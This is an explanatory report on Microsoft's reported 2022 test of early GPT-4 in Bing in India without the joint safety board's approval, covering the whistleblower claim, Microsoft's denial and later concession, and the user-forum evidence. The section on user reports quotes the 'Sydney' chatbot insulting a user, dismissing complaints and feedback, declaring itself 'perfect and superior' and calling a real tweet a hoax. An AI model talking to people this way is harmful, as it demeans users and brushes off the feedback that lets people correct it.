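# Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in Bing in India, 2022

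## What were Bing, Sydney and GPT-4 in late 2022?

Bing is Microsoft's web search engine, and GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word; with further training it can answer questions and hold a conversation. In June 2024 a former OpenAI researcher said publicly that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in late 2022, months before its release, without the approval of a safety board the two companies shared. Microsoft first denied this and later reversed itself.

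The reported India test was a flight, which is engineers' term for a limited live test that shows a new version of a product to a small share of real users, often in one country. It is hard to reconstruct because Microsoft already had an experimental chatbot in Bing in India, code-named Sydney, that was older than GPT-4. A person in India who chatted with Bing in November 2022 might therefore have been using an old model or a new one, and nothing on the screen would have shown which.

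### Two companies and two boards

By 2022 Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, supplied the computing on which OpenAI trained its models through its cloud business, Azure, and had rights to use those models in its own products. In the post that introduced its chatbot ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had trained both ChatGPT and the underlying GPT-3.5 models on Azure. For GPT-4 the two companies designed a supercomputer together, according to OpenAI's release post. In the acknowledgements of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI also thanked the Bing team and Microsoft's safety teams for their partnership on "safe deployment". The two companies announced a renewed partnership in January 2023, according to Engadget's *Microsoft confirms Bing runs on the new GPT-4 model*, so any test in late 2022 fell under the earlier arrangement.

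Accounts of the India test mention two boards. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was a joint Microsoft-OpenAI body meant to review powerful models before release. The other was the board of directors of the OpenAI nonprofit, which governed the company.

### One model, several chatbots

The name "GPT-4" covers a trained model, several fine-tuned versions of that model, and the products that companies built on them.

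OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict the next word in a document. The result, called a base model, makes a poor chatbot because it may continue the text after a question without answering it. OpenAI wrote that the base model needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions".

Fine-tuning turns a base model into something that converses. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks and the company's safety work, sets out the steps:

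1. Human trainers write examples of good replies, and OpenAI trains the model to imitate them.
2. The trainers rank several of the model's replies to the same prompt from best to worst.
3. OpenAI uses those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much the average trainer would like a given reply.
4. A learning algorithm then adjusts GPT-4 towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

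The last three steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A company can use them to shape a model's conduct as well as its helpfulness, because it can tell its trainers to reward refusals of dangerous requests. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on grades from another copy of GPT-4, which used a written rubric to distinguish refusals in the desired style from evasive refusals and harmful answers.

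The model's ability comes mostly from the first stage of training, and its manner largely from the second. The base model and the fine-tuned model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tested them on. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the score rose substantially after RLHF.

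Different rounds of fine-tuning can also change the same model's behavior in different ways. OpenAI published answers from an early version of GPT-4 beside answers from a later one. When asked how to create a bomb, the early version gave an overview of possible steps, while the later version refused. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, the early version refused, while the later one listed shops. OpenAI chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often the versions differed. They do show that "less safe" is too simple a description of the early version, which was looser on some requests and stricter on others.

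In the System Card, OpenAI used the label "GPT-4-early" for one particular version, which it had fine-tuned to follow instructions and given minimal safety measures. In the wider sense, early GPT-4 means any version in use before 14 March 2023, including that version, the base model, and whatever Microsoft was running in Bing. These may not have been the same, so a finding about OpenAI's GPT-4-early does not automatically hold for a Microsoft chatbot.

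The product is built on top of the fine-tuned model. A company can give the model standing instructions on style and task (OpenAI calls these the system message), feed it outside information, filter its output and limit the length of a conversation. Microsoft called its own layer Prometheus, and Jordi Ribas, its corporate vice president for search and AI, described it in *Building the New Bing*. A component called the Bing Orchestrator takes the user's question and uses both Bing and the GPT model to generate a series of internal search queries. Bing's results then go to the model, which composes an answer from them. Ribas called this grounding. It let Bing answer questions about current news, which the model could not do alone because its training data stopped at a fixed date. Prometheus also added citations to the answer and attached ordinary Bing results such as weather or sports scores.

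Two companies could start from one model and end up with chatbots that behaved quite differently. ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had fine-tuned for dialogue. Bing Chat, which Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, used GPT-4, which Microsoft had customised for search and combined with Prometheus. From March 2023, paying ChatGPT users could also use OpenAI's version of GPT-4.

It is less clear how far Microsoft customised the model. Ribas explained Prometheus at some length, but did not say whether OpenAI had supplied a base model or one it had already fine-tuned. Much of the chatbot's manner was Microsoft's own work if it started from a base model, whereas a fine-tuned model would also have reflected OpenAI's choices. A chatbot's tone is weak evidence of which model it uses, because fine-tuning and instructions can change the tone of the same underlying model.

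### From the first chat tests to GPT-4's release

Sydney came well before GPT-4. Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston told the Verge that the name was an old codename for "a chat feature based on earlier models", which the company began testing in India in late 2020. Fortune (2023) reprinted her statement, and Microsoft gave nearly the same account in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*. One trade-press article, *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*, puts the Indian tests in late 2021. Microsoft's own date is the better one to use, though Fortune and Semafor both relied on the company's word for it. Sydney may also have been tested outside India, since Semafor quoted a tweet saying it had run in several markets for a year.

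The name "Sydney" appeared again after the experiment, in the chatbot's replies in 2022 and 2023, so it can mean a feature from 2020 in one account and the Bing Chat of February 2023 in another. Sydney cannot have been GPT-4 at the start. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI finished training that model in August 2022, nearly two years after the date Microsoft gives for the first Indian tests. Roulston's phrase about earlier models therefore fits the beginning of the tests, but it leaves open what Microsoft did with the feature later.

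OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for flaws in GPT-4 in the same month that the model's training ended, and eventually recruited more than 50. OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch.

Microsoft got the model at about the time training ended. "Last Summer, OpenAI shared their next generation GPT model with us," Ribas wrote in his post for Microsoft. He was writing about two weeks into the public preview of Bing Chat, so he meant the summer of 2022. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that OpenAI had shown the company the technology "early last summer", which would have been before training ended. The two accounts could both be right, because OpenAI had checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training, and safety-tested some of them before August. Smith may also have meant a demonstration,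 and Ribas the handover of a model to build on. Neither man gave a day or a month.

The handover establishes only that Microsoft had the opportunity to test GPT-4 in Bing in India. From the second half of 2022 it had the new model, engineers working on putting it into Bing, and a chat feature it had already tried on users in India. However, Ribas wrote in his post that the Bing team had learnt more in two weeks from real users than "in several months in the lab", which seems to imply that no real users had tried the model before February 2023. But he made that remark in passing in a promotional post, and nobody had asked him about India.

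On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about hostile replies from a chatbot called Sydney, though Fortune could not authenticate the exchange. The complaint came before the public craze for chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT a week later, on 30 November, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). Microsoft launched Bing Chat about eleven weeks after the complaint.

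Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 (Kniskern, *Microsoft opens up about Prometheus, the model powering Bing Chat*). It began as a limited preview on desktop computers, with a waiting list. In its launch post, Microsoft said Bing now ran on a "next-generation OpenAI large language model" that was more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search, but did not name the model. The preview grew quickly, and by 16 March there was almost no wait (Morris, 2023, *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone*).

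On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing was running on it, as Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023) reports. Many people had assumed this, GeekWire noted, but Microsoft had never said it. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft corporate vice president, told users that anyone who had tried the preview in the previous five weeks had already used "an early version of this powerful model". Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023) includes a Twitter post in which Ribas said that the next-generation model inside Prometheus was GPT-4.

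Ribas's account of the summer handover had mentioned only a next-generation GPT model. The confirmation in his March tweet lets readers identify that model as GPT-4.

Mehdi's confirmation on 14 March was about the preview that began in February 2023. His figure of five weeks goes back to 7 February, the day of the launch. He also said six weeks, and Search Engine Roundtable quoted both figures. Six weeks would begin a week before the public could use the product, so it looks like loose rounding. He neither confirmed nor ruled out that Microsoft had given Bing users in India access to GPT-4 in 2022.

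## Who made the claim, and how did Microsoft answer it?

Mehdi's statement of March 2023 left open whether people in India had used GPT-4 before the public preview. The question came up again on 4 June 2024, when Kevin Roose of the New York Times published an article about safety complaints inside OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose about the India test in an interview. Microsoft disputed the account in the same article, but by early August it had changed its answer.

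### Kokotajlo's position at OpenAI

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and the company asked him to forecast AI progress, according to Roose's article as reprinted in the NZ Herald. He was not one of OpenAI's directors. Former directors later gave their own separate accounts of the India test, in a 2025 book and in the New Yorker in 2026.

Kokotajlo was also very worried about AI. Before joining OpenAI he had predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program able to do anything a human can, might arrive in 2050. By June 2024 he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50 per cent, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. He told Roose that in 2023 he had urged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April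 2024.

OpenAI asked Kokotajlo to sign exit papers that would have barred him from criticising the company. He refused, even though he expected to lose his vested shares, which he valued at about $1.7 million and which made up most of his wealth. He wrote on Twitter on 4 June that he and his wife had decided his freedom to speak was worth more than the shares (the blogger thezvi reprinted the statement in full in *OpenAI #8*). After Vox reported on the exit agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so.

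His willingness to give up that much money is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right about India, because most of what he said about the test came from other people.

### What he claimed, and how he knew

Kokotajlo brought up the India test as an example of a wider problem. In his view OpenAI had safety procedures, including the DSB it shared with Microsoft, but they rarely seemed to slow anything down. His account of the test contains five claims:

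1. In 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India.
2. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.
3. Microsoft had not obtained the DSB's approval before the test.
4. The DSB learned of the test through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users.
5. The DSB then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling out the new Bing more broadly.

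Kokotajlo had very little first-hand knowledge of this. He could say from his own experience that colleagues held a certain belief about the model and that someone had told him about the missing approval. Roose did not describe him as a member of the DSB or as having worked on Bing, and a forecaster would not normally have been involved in either.

Roose's wording about the model is especially cautious. He wrote that "some OpenAI employees believed" the new Bing contained GPT-4, without saying how many employees or what their jobs were. The phrase could describe an engineer who had helped Microsoft set up the model and knew whether Bing was using it, or someone who had only heard about the test and was guessing.

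Roose wrote that Kokotajlo "was told" Microsoft had not obtained the approval, but did not say who told him or when. The same sentence also covers the reports of strange behaviour and the DSB's failure to act. Its wording leaves unclear whether Kokotajlo heard about these from the same person, learned of them some other way, or saw some of it himself. It seems safest to treat them as second-hand too.

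Public events confirm part of the claim about the wider rollout. Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023 and opened it to almost everyone within weeks, so the DSB clearly did not stop it. Kokotajlo's claim that the DSB's members did nothing concerns their private dealings. Outsiders could not see whether they had discussed the Indian reports, asked for changes or considered a delay.

Roose also left out details that would have made the account easier to check, such as the month of the test and the number of users. He did not say whether the reports of strange behaviour were public complaints or messages that reached OpenAI privately. A complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's forum in November 2022 fits the description, but Kokotajlo did not mention it in the article.

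Kokotajlo did not repeat the claim in the other texts he signed that day. His Twitter statement covered OpenAI's priorities, its exit agreements and the lack of outside oversight, but did not mention Microsoft or Bing. The open letter that he and other AI employees published on 4 June, which thezvi also reprinted, does not name them either. The passage on India in Roose's article does not quote Kokotajlo directly, so in early June the public had only Roose's paraphrase of his account, much of which Kokotajlo had heard from colleagues.

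### Why nobody closer to the test spoke up

Confidentiality agreements may partly explain why the story came from a forecaster rather than from members of the DSB or engineers on the Bing project, who would have known far more. The open letter's signatories wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and six of those eleven withheld their names, including all four who still worked there.

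Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who advised the group without charge, told Roose that whistleblower protections typically apply to reports of illegal activity. In the article, Kokotajlo alleged that Microsoft had bypassed a review it had agreed on with OpenAI, but not that the India test had broken any law. An employee who reported such a thing might therefore have had no legal protection, however serious it was.

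Some people at OpenAI, including Joshua Achiam, thought the signatories were asking for too much. Achiam wrote in reply that safety staff had always been free to discuss the dangers of AI in public, so long as they did not share confidential information. He thought the letter would have given them "carte blanche" to disclose company secrets on their own judgement, which could be dangerous. He would have supported a narrower proposal about discussing risks without confidential material.

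The India test doesn't fit neatly into Achiam's distinction. Anyone can argue that companies should review their models before release without knowing a company's secrets, but to say that a particular company skipped a review, someone has to reveal what happened inside it. Kokotajlo's claim revealed nothing about how GPT-4 worked, but a broad confidentiality agreement could well have covered it.

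### Frank Shaw's denial

Microsoft's answer came from its spokesperson Frank Shaw. In the article as the NZ Herald printed it, he disputed Kokotajlo's claims and made three statements:

- The India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.
- Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023.
- A "predecessor" to the DSB had reviewed and approved that release.

Shaw denied that the tests in India had used OpenAI's technology, but he did not deny that there had been tests. His defence on the missing approval depended on his being right about the technology, because a body that reviewed OpenAI's models would have had nothing to approve if Microsoft had used only its own.

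His denial agreed with what Microsoft had told Semafor about Sydney in February 2023, and his date for the first release matched the company's confirmation in March 2023, which Fortune reported at the time. An informed reader in June 2024 would have had some reason to believe him.

The word "predecessor" was odder, because Microsoft had told the British government in October 2023 that the DSB's processes went back to 2021. An earlier body therefore seems unlikely.

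Kokotajlo said that the DSB did nothing to stop the wider rollout, and Shaw said that a forerunner of the DSB had reviewed and approved it. Both could be true, since reviewers who approved the rollout would not have stopped it. Shaw's reply, as Roose reported it, did not address the more important question of whether the reviewers knew how Bing had behaved in India when they gave their approval, and whether they weighed it.

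OpenAI was well placed to settle the matter, because it shared the DSB with Microsoft and would have known whether its model was in Bing. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held told Roose that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk". She also said employees had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. She did not mention India, Bing or the DSB in her quoted remarks.

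### How people first received the claim

The story rested on one former employee's account, which Microsoft flatly denied, and it made little impression at first. Platformer, a newsletter on technology companies, published *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) the same day. The article said that readers hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. It described the Bing story as Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" and added that Microsoft denied it.

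Platformer also changed the claim when it shortened it. Its summary said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing "without proper testing". Kokotajlo's complaint was that Microsoft had used the first GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, without the DSB's approval. A company can test a model thoroughly and still skip a joint review. The summary also left out India, which would have helped anyone looking for other evidence.

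Still, the newsletter's caution was reasonable at the time. It acknowledged that the signatories' agreements with OpenAI might explain why their charges seemed so thin. It also predicted that readers would read their existing views on AI safety into the letter, and Kokotajlo's own forecasts probably encouraged this. Anyone who found a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe absurd could easily dismiss his story about Bing as well. But the story did not depend on his forecasts, and Microsoft could say whether it had used GPT-4 in India because Bing was its own product.

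### Microsoft's reversal

Microsoft had done so within about nine weeks. On 8 August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about whistleblowers and conflicts of interest at OpenAI (Office of Senator Warren, 2024). They wrote that Microsoft had first denied the secret testing, "before reversing course" after the former employee's report and press scrutiny. They also wrote that Microsoft had admitted to using early GPT-4 in India "prior to safety approval".

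Warren and Trahan cited Roose's article of 4 June for both the denial and the reversal. The NZ Herald's reprint contains only the denial. Most likely, Microsoft corrected itself after publication and the Times updated its article online, while the reprint kept the original text. That would place the reversal between 4 June and 8 August 2024.

By their account, Microsoft conceded that the Bing test in India had used an early version of GPT-4, and that Microsoft had used the model before the safety approval was in place. The first concession contradicts Shaw's statement that the tests had used no OpenAI model of any kind, and it means that the OpenAI employees in Kokotajlo's account were right.

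In the second concession, Microsoft admitted that the test had no approval beforehand, but not that it needed one. The company might still have argued that the DSB's rules did not cover a limited live test. "Prior to safety approval" also suggests that approval eventually came, which would fit Shaw's claim that reviewers had approved the release in early 2023.

Warren and Trahan did not say in their letter how many people in India used the new Bing, how long the test lasted or how much of what users saw came from GPT-4. Their description would fit a test on a few thousand searches or on millions. They also did not say that Microsoft had conceded anything about the reports of strange behaviour or about what the DSB did next.

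The letter is also a second-hand account, and a slightly careless one:

- Its authors wrote that Microsoft had denied that the secret testing took place, whereas Shaw had spoken of "the India tests" as a fact and denied only that they used OpenAI's models.
- They called the DSB "OpenAI's safety board", although Microsoft shared it.
- They quoted the open letter's signatories as having "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words come from the email in which Kokotajlo told his team he was leaving, and they do not appear in the open letter.

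These slips cast little doubt on the main point. Two members of Congress stated twice, in a signed public letter with footnotes, that Microsoft had admitted using GPT-4 in India. It is hard to see how they could have got that wrong, since the article they cited had originally contained the opposite. Their exact phrasing is less reliable, because "prior to safety approval" may be their own summary. An argument about the DSB's rules should not rest on those words.

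It is unclear why Shaw's first answer was wrong. He may have been misinformed. Microsoft had tested older chat models in India from late 2020, and a colleague asked about "the India tests" could have had those in mind. Alternatively, he or whoever briefed him may have known the truth and hoped the story would fade. The letter's brief mention of a reversal fits either explanation. The episode shows that Microsoft's statements about India, including those it made in February 2023, were not reliable without further support.

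The reversal also makes the rest of Kokotajlo's account somewhat more credible. The people he had relied on were right about the model and the missing approval, the two points Microsoft was best placed to rebut. But they might have known about the model from working with it and still had only a vague idea of what the DSB's members had heard or decided.

### Did Microsoft admit it in 2024 or in 2026?

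Some later coverage gives a different date. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), Microsoft confirmed the test only after the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The Indian site dates the investigation to 7 April 2026. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) appeared on the evening of 6 April in New York, when it was already 7 April in India.

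Microsoft cannot have first admitted the test in 2026, because Warren and Trahan had cited the admission almost twenty months earlier. Microsoft may have confirmed the test again in 2026. The mistake is easy to understand, because the Indian article gives no date for Shaw's denial to the Times and goes straight on to the confirmation, so a reader would naturally think the two were days apart.

Madhyamam Online also repeated claims from the New Yorker that Kokotajlo had not made in 2024, including that India was the first country where real users used GPT-4 without knowing it and that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. If OpenAI gave that advice beforehand, some of its staff must have known the test was coming, which is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's claim that the DSB found out from reports of Bing's behaviour. Perhaps the people who gave the advice were not on the DSB or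 did not tell it. It is also possible that the advice was about the public launch of Bing Chat and that someone later confused the two events.

The New Yorker's reporting added a second former OpenAI researcher who spoke on the record by name, Jacob Hilton, who had signed the June 2024 open letter alongside Kokotajlo. According to the Indian site's summary, Hilton said the episode had been "kind of completely ignored". His remark supports the complaint that the DSB carried little weight, but the quotation is too short to show who ignored what, or how Hilton knew.

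### What Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI

The India test was a small part of the August 2024 letter, most of which concerned protections for whistleblowers and Altman's personal investments. The letter cited the test as evidence that OpenAI put profit before safety, and then immediately discussed the firing of Altman by OpenAI's directors in November 2023. It quoted complaints from former directors that he had withheld information and misrepresented what was happening at the company. Those complaints are general and do not mention India, though their placement could lead a reader to think the test was among the things he had withheld.

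The fourth of the letter's five numbered questions dealt with safety reviews. Warren and Trahan asked whether OpenAI had changed its review process since two events: Microsoft's admission about India, and a warning from an OpenAI employee that the company had rushed the safety work on GPT-4o, a model it released in May 2024. In the text from Senator Warren's office, they then made several more specific requests:

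- a detailed account of every case in which an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols;
- a description of the circumstances, if any, in which a product could skip the review;
- a flowchart of the process, showing who could veto a release and when someone else could overrule them;
- the capability threshold above which a model needed the DSB's approval, and how the DSB reached its decisions;
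- an answer on whether OpenAI's planned agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, would allow the institute to delay or stop a release.

The request about the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) followed from a letter that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had sent to a different group of senators a week earlier, on 31 July. Kwon had said that the DSB would approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold, and Warren and Trahan asked what the threshold was. They don't seem to have realised that this was the same board whose approval Microsoft had lacked in India, since they had called that one "OpenAI's safety board" a few pages before.

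A full answer to these questions would have resolved much of the remaining uncertainty about the India test. OpenAI would have had to either include the test in the list of bypassed reviews or say that it thought the test had needed no review. The flowchart would have shown whether anyone at OpenAI could have stopped Microsoft from using the model.

But Warren and Trahan put the questions only to OpenAI, although Microsoft had run the test, knew how many people had taken part, and had given the press a false answer about it. By asking Altman to account for OpenAI products that had bypassed review, they treated OpenAI as responsible for what its partner did with its model. That position is defensible, but it assumes that OpenAI had some means of controlling Microsoft.

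They asked for answers by 22 August 2024. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever gave them any.

### The claims one by one

"Conceded" in this table means that Microsoft had admitted the point by 8 August 2024, according to Warren and Trahan.

| Claim | Who supports it, and on what knowledge | Microsoft's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 | Kokotajlo, who did not say how he knew | Never denied: Shaw himself spoke of "the India tests" |
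| The test used early GPT-4 | Unnamed OpenAI employees who believed it, according to Kokotajlo | Denied on 4 June 2024, then conceded |
| Microsoft did not have the DSB's approval beforehand | Kokotajlo, who had heard it from someone he did not name | Disputed on 4 June 2024 on the ground that the test used no OpenAI model, then conceded; whether the test needed approval is a separate question |
| The DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely | Kokotajlo, probably second-hand | Disputed only in general terms; not among the points conceded |
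| The DSB did nothing to stop the wider rollout | Kokotajlo, probably second-hand; Hilton's remark in 2026 points the same way | Shaw said that a "predecessor" to the DSB had reviewed and approved the release of early 2023; not among the points conceded |

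## What did users in India report, and which model were they using?

The best public evidence of how Bing's chatbot behaved in India in late 2022 is a single thread on Microsoft's support forum. Deepa Gupta started it on 23 November 2022 under the title "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving", and other users added their experiences over the following weeks. The thread includes some of the chatbot's replies, but nothing in them identifies the model. Microsoft later conceded that it had used early GPT-4 in India, but it does not seem to have said whether Gupta was using it.

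### Gupta's conversation

Gupta told the chatbot that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was better than Bing's AI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*, the chatbot's replies then became very rude. They included a story in which its creator was on a secret mission to expose Sophia and save the world. In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) described the chatbot as obsessed with this fictional battle.

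Much of the rest of the exchange consisted of Gupta trying to complain and the chatbot dismissing the attempt:

- Gupta asked to speak to the chatbot's creator, and the reply was that he was too busy and important.
- Gupta threatened to report the chatbot. It replied "That is a useless action", and a few sentences later, "You are irrelevant and doomed."
- Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, and the chatbot called Gupta "either delusional or paranoid".
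- In answer to an offer of feedback, the chatbot replied that it did not need any, because "I am perfect and superior."

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* noted that Gupta also grew more aggressive as the conversation went on, swearing at the chatbot and threatening to expose it. This doesn't excuse the chatbot's replies, but it helps explain them, because a language model predicts a plausible continuation of the text it is given, and in a quarrel that is often another insult.

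Mollman (2023), in Fortune's *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, and Al-Sibai, in Futurism's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, both said they could not authenticate the exchange. Neither article includes an interview with Gupta. A forgery seems very unlikely, though. Digital Trends checked the edit history for its article *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* and found that nobody had revised the question or the replies since their original dates. A forger in November 2022 would also have had to invent a very particular style of abuse that most people first saw from Bing Chat three months later.

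### The other posts and the support agent

In an exchange dated 5 December, the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still chief executive of Twitter. Elon Musk had bought the company and dismissed Agrawal in late October. When the user pointed out that Musk was now the owner, the chatbot accused the user of spreading disinformation, according to Al-Sibai. The Decoder attributes the argument to Gupta and reports that Gupta offered one of Musk's own tweets as proof. The chatbot said someone had faked the tweet with an online tool and called it "a hoax that was designed to mislead and confuse people".

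Another user reported having access to the chatbot from the second week of December to the first week of January. This user also argued with it, and posted one of its replies, which made nearly the same contrast repeatedly, as in "You are wrong, and I am right. You are mistaken, and I am correct," and ended with "You are human, and I am bot." Semafor quoted a user, possibly the same one, who thought Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely.

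The thread therefore contains complaints from at least two people over about six weeks. Every hostile exchange from those weeks that the press reported in February 2023 came from this thread. The very small number of complaints is a poor measure of how often the chatbot was rude, because most people who dislike an experimental feature close it or use a feedback button inside the product, and few look for a support forum.

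Users who reported problems found nobody who could help. The customer service representative who answered Gupta did not recognise the product. "I'm not quite sure I understand your post," she wrote, and asked whether it was about Bing. The team running the experiment had apparently not briefed customer service, so Gupta's post had no obvious route to the engineers.

It seems the engineers never saw this feedback. On 19 February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran advertising and web services at Microsoft, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". According to Semafor, he also claimed that nobody had sent in this kind of criticism, but later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some complaints.

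Parakhin's tweet is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's account, in which the joint safety board learned of the India test from a series of reports about Bing's strange behaviour. If the executive responsible for Bing had not heard of such complaints, the board seems unlikely to have heard of them. Perhaps the reports reached it through other people at Microsoft or OpenAI without Parakhin knowing. Or he may have tweeted carelessly, since he was defending the product in public during a bad week. In either case, Gupta's post is probably not one of the reports Kokotajlo had in mind, because it seems not to have reached anyone responsible for the model.

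### How the thread came to light

The thread had been on Microsoft's website for almost three months before anyone outside the forum paid attention to it. On 20 February 2023, Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the information-mapping company Nomic, posted a link to it on Mastodon. By then, Bing Chat's hostile replies to American users had been in the news for a week. Schmidt wrote that the chatbot had apparently shown "some of the same issues" in India and Indonesia before Microsoft launched it in the United States.

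The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus brought Gupta's report to a wider audience in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (2023). He had received a tip on Twitter and at first took it for a hoax, but he traced it to Mastodon and from there to the original on Microsoft's site. Most of the press coverage followed within days. Journalists mainly wanted to know whether Microsoft had known about the chatbot's behaviour before the launch. They had less reason to ask which model Gupta had used, because Microsoft had not yet said that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4.

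The forum has since gone offline. Willison noted this in July 2025 and linked to an archived copy of the thread, which preserves what Gupta and the others wrote. Without the forum, it is harder to look for similar complaints from the same weeks, or for older ones that would help to show how Sydney behaved before GPT-4 existed. There was at least one older thread, a 2021 discussion of a Bing chatbot named Sydney, which a reader linked to in a comment on Marcus's article.

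The evidence for tests in Indonesia is thinner than for India, but it is reasonably good. When someone on Twitter asked Parakhin which markets he meant, he said mostly India and Indonesia. Schmidt may have learned about Indonesia from him, and The Decoder and Digital Trends both seem to have followed Schmidt, so these mentions may all go back to Parakhin. However, he was the executive in charge and had no obvious reason to make this up. None of the coverage includes a complaint from an Indonesian user. Parakhin was also talking about Sydney over a whole year, so his answer does not show that anyone in Indonesia used GPT-4.

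### What Microsoft said in February 2023

Microsoft gave nearly the same statement to several news organisations that week. The company called Sydney "an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models", and said that what it learned from the tests had informed the new Bing. The versions describe the time and place of the tests differently.

| Who received the statement | The model | When the tests began | Where |
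|---|---|---|---|
| The Verge | "earlier models" | "late 2020" | India |
| Semafor | "earlier models" | "late 2020" | India |
| Al-Sibai, for Futurism | "earlier models" | "more than a year ago" | Not stated |
| Digital Trends | "earlier models" | "more than a year ago" | Not stated |

The dates are consistent, since late 2020 was more than a year before February 2023. In *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It*, Al-Sibai treated the statement as confirmation of the Indian tests, but the version Futurism received does not mention India.

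The Digital Trends version is the most revealing because the reporter had asked specifically whether Microsoft tested Bing Chat in India and Indonesia between November and January. Microsoft replied with a sentence about a feature it had begun testing more than a year earlier, and neither confirmed nor denied any testing in those three months.

The wording doesn't rule out GPT-4 in November 2022, since Microsoft could have moved the feature to a newer model after the tests began. "Earlier" could also mean an earlier version of GPT-4 than the one in the public preview, which Microsoft described three weeks afterwards as "an early version" of GPT-4.

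A reader in February 2023 would not have taken Microsoft's statement that way. Microsoft also said that it was "working on more advanced models", which suggested that Gupta had used an obsolete predecessor. The company had a commercial reason to be vague, because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4 and neither company would say whether Bing used it. After the later concession, though, the statement looks incomplete at best, because Microsoft had used early GPT-4 in India in 2022 but talked about 2020 when reporters asked about India.

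### Early GPT-4 or an older model?

Gupta may have been part of the India test, with early GPT-4 producing the replies. Or Gupta may have been using the older Sydney, which could have run on one of Microsoft's own models or on an OpenAI model such as GPT-3.5. No source says that Microsoft ever used GPT-3.5 this way, however.

The chatbot's name and appearance don't show which model users had. The technology journalist Tom Warren, in *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years*, reported that users in India and China had spotted the chatbot in the first half of 2021, and that by late that year others had noticed it calling itself Sydney. Its interface, with a blue orb, closely resembled the one Microsoft launched in 2023.

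**The date.** Microsoft already had GPT-4 by November 2022, so Gupta could have been using it. But the older Sydney was available too.

People familiar with Microsoft's early chatbot work told Tom Warren that Sydney had "far less personality until late last year", meaning late 2022. In his tweets, Parakhin described Sydney's development as a series of gradual changes. Sydney started on Turing-Megatron, a large language model that Microsoft built with Nvidia, and had moved to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, by February 2023. The switch to GPT-4 probably caused the change in personality.

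This seems to me the strongest evidence that Gupta was talking to GPT-4, but it isn't conclusive. Warren's sources are anonymous, and "late last year" could mean December as easily as October. Microsoft could also have changed Sydney's personality without replacing the model, by giving it new instructions or training it on different sample conversations.

The timing of the complaints also suggests that a new model had arrived shortly before them. Sydney had been talking to people in India for about two years, but the known hostile exchanges all date from 23 November 2022 or later. However, Parakhin's team missed these complaints and could have missed earlier ones too. Journalists were looking for posts from just before the launch and may not have searched for any from 2021.

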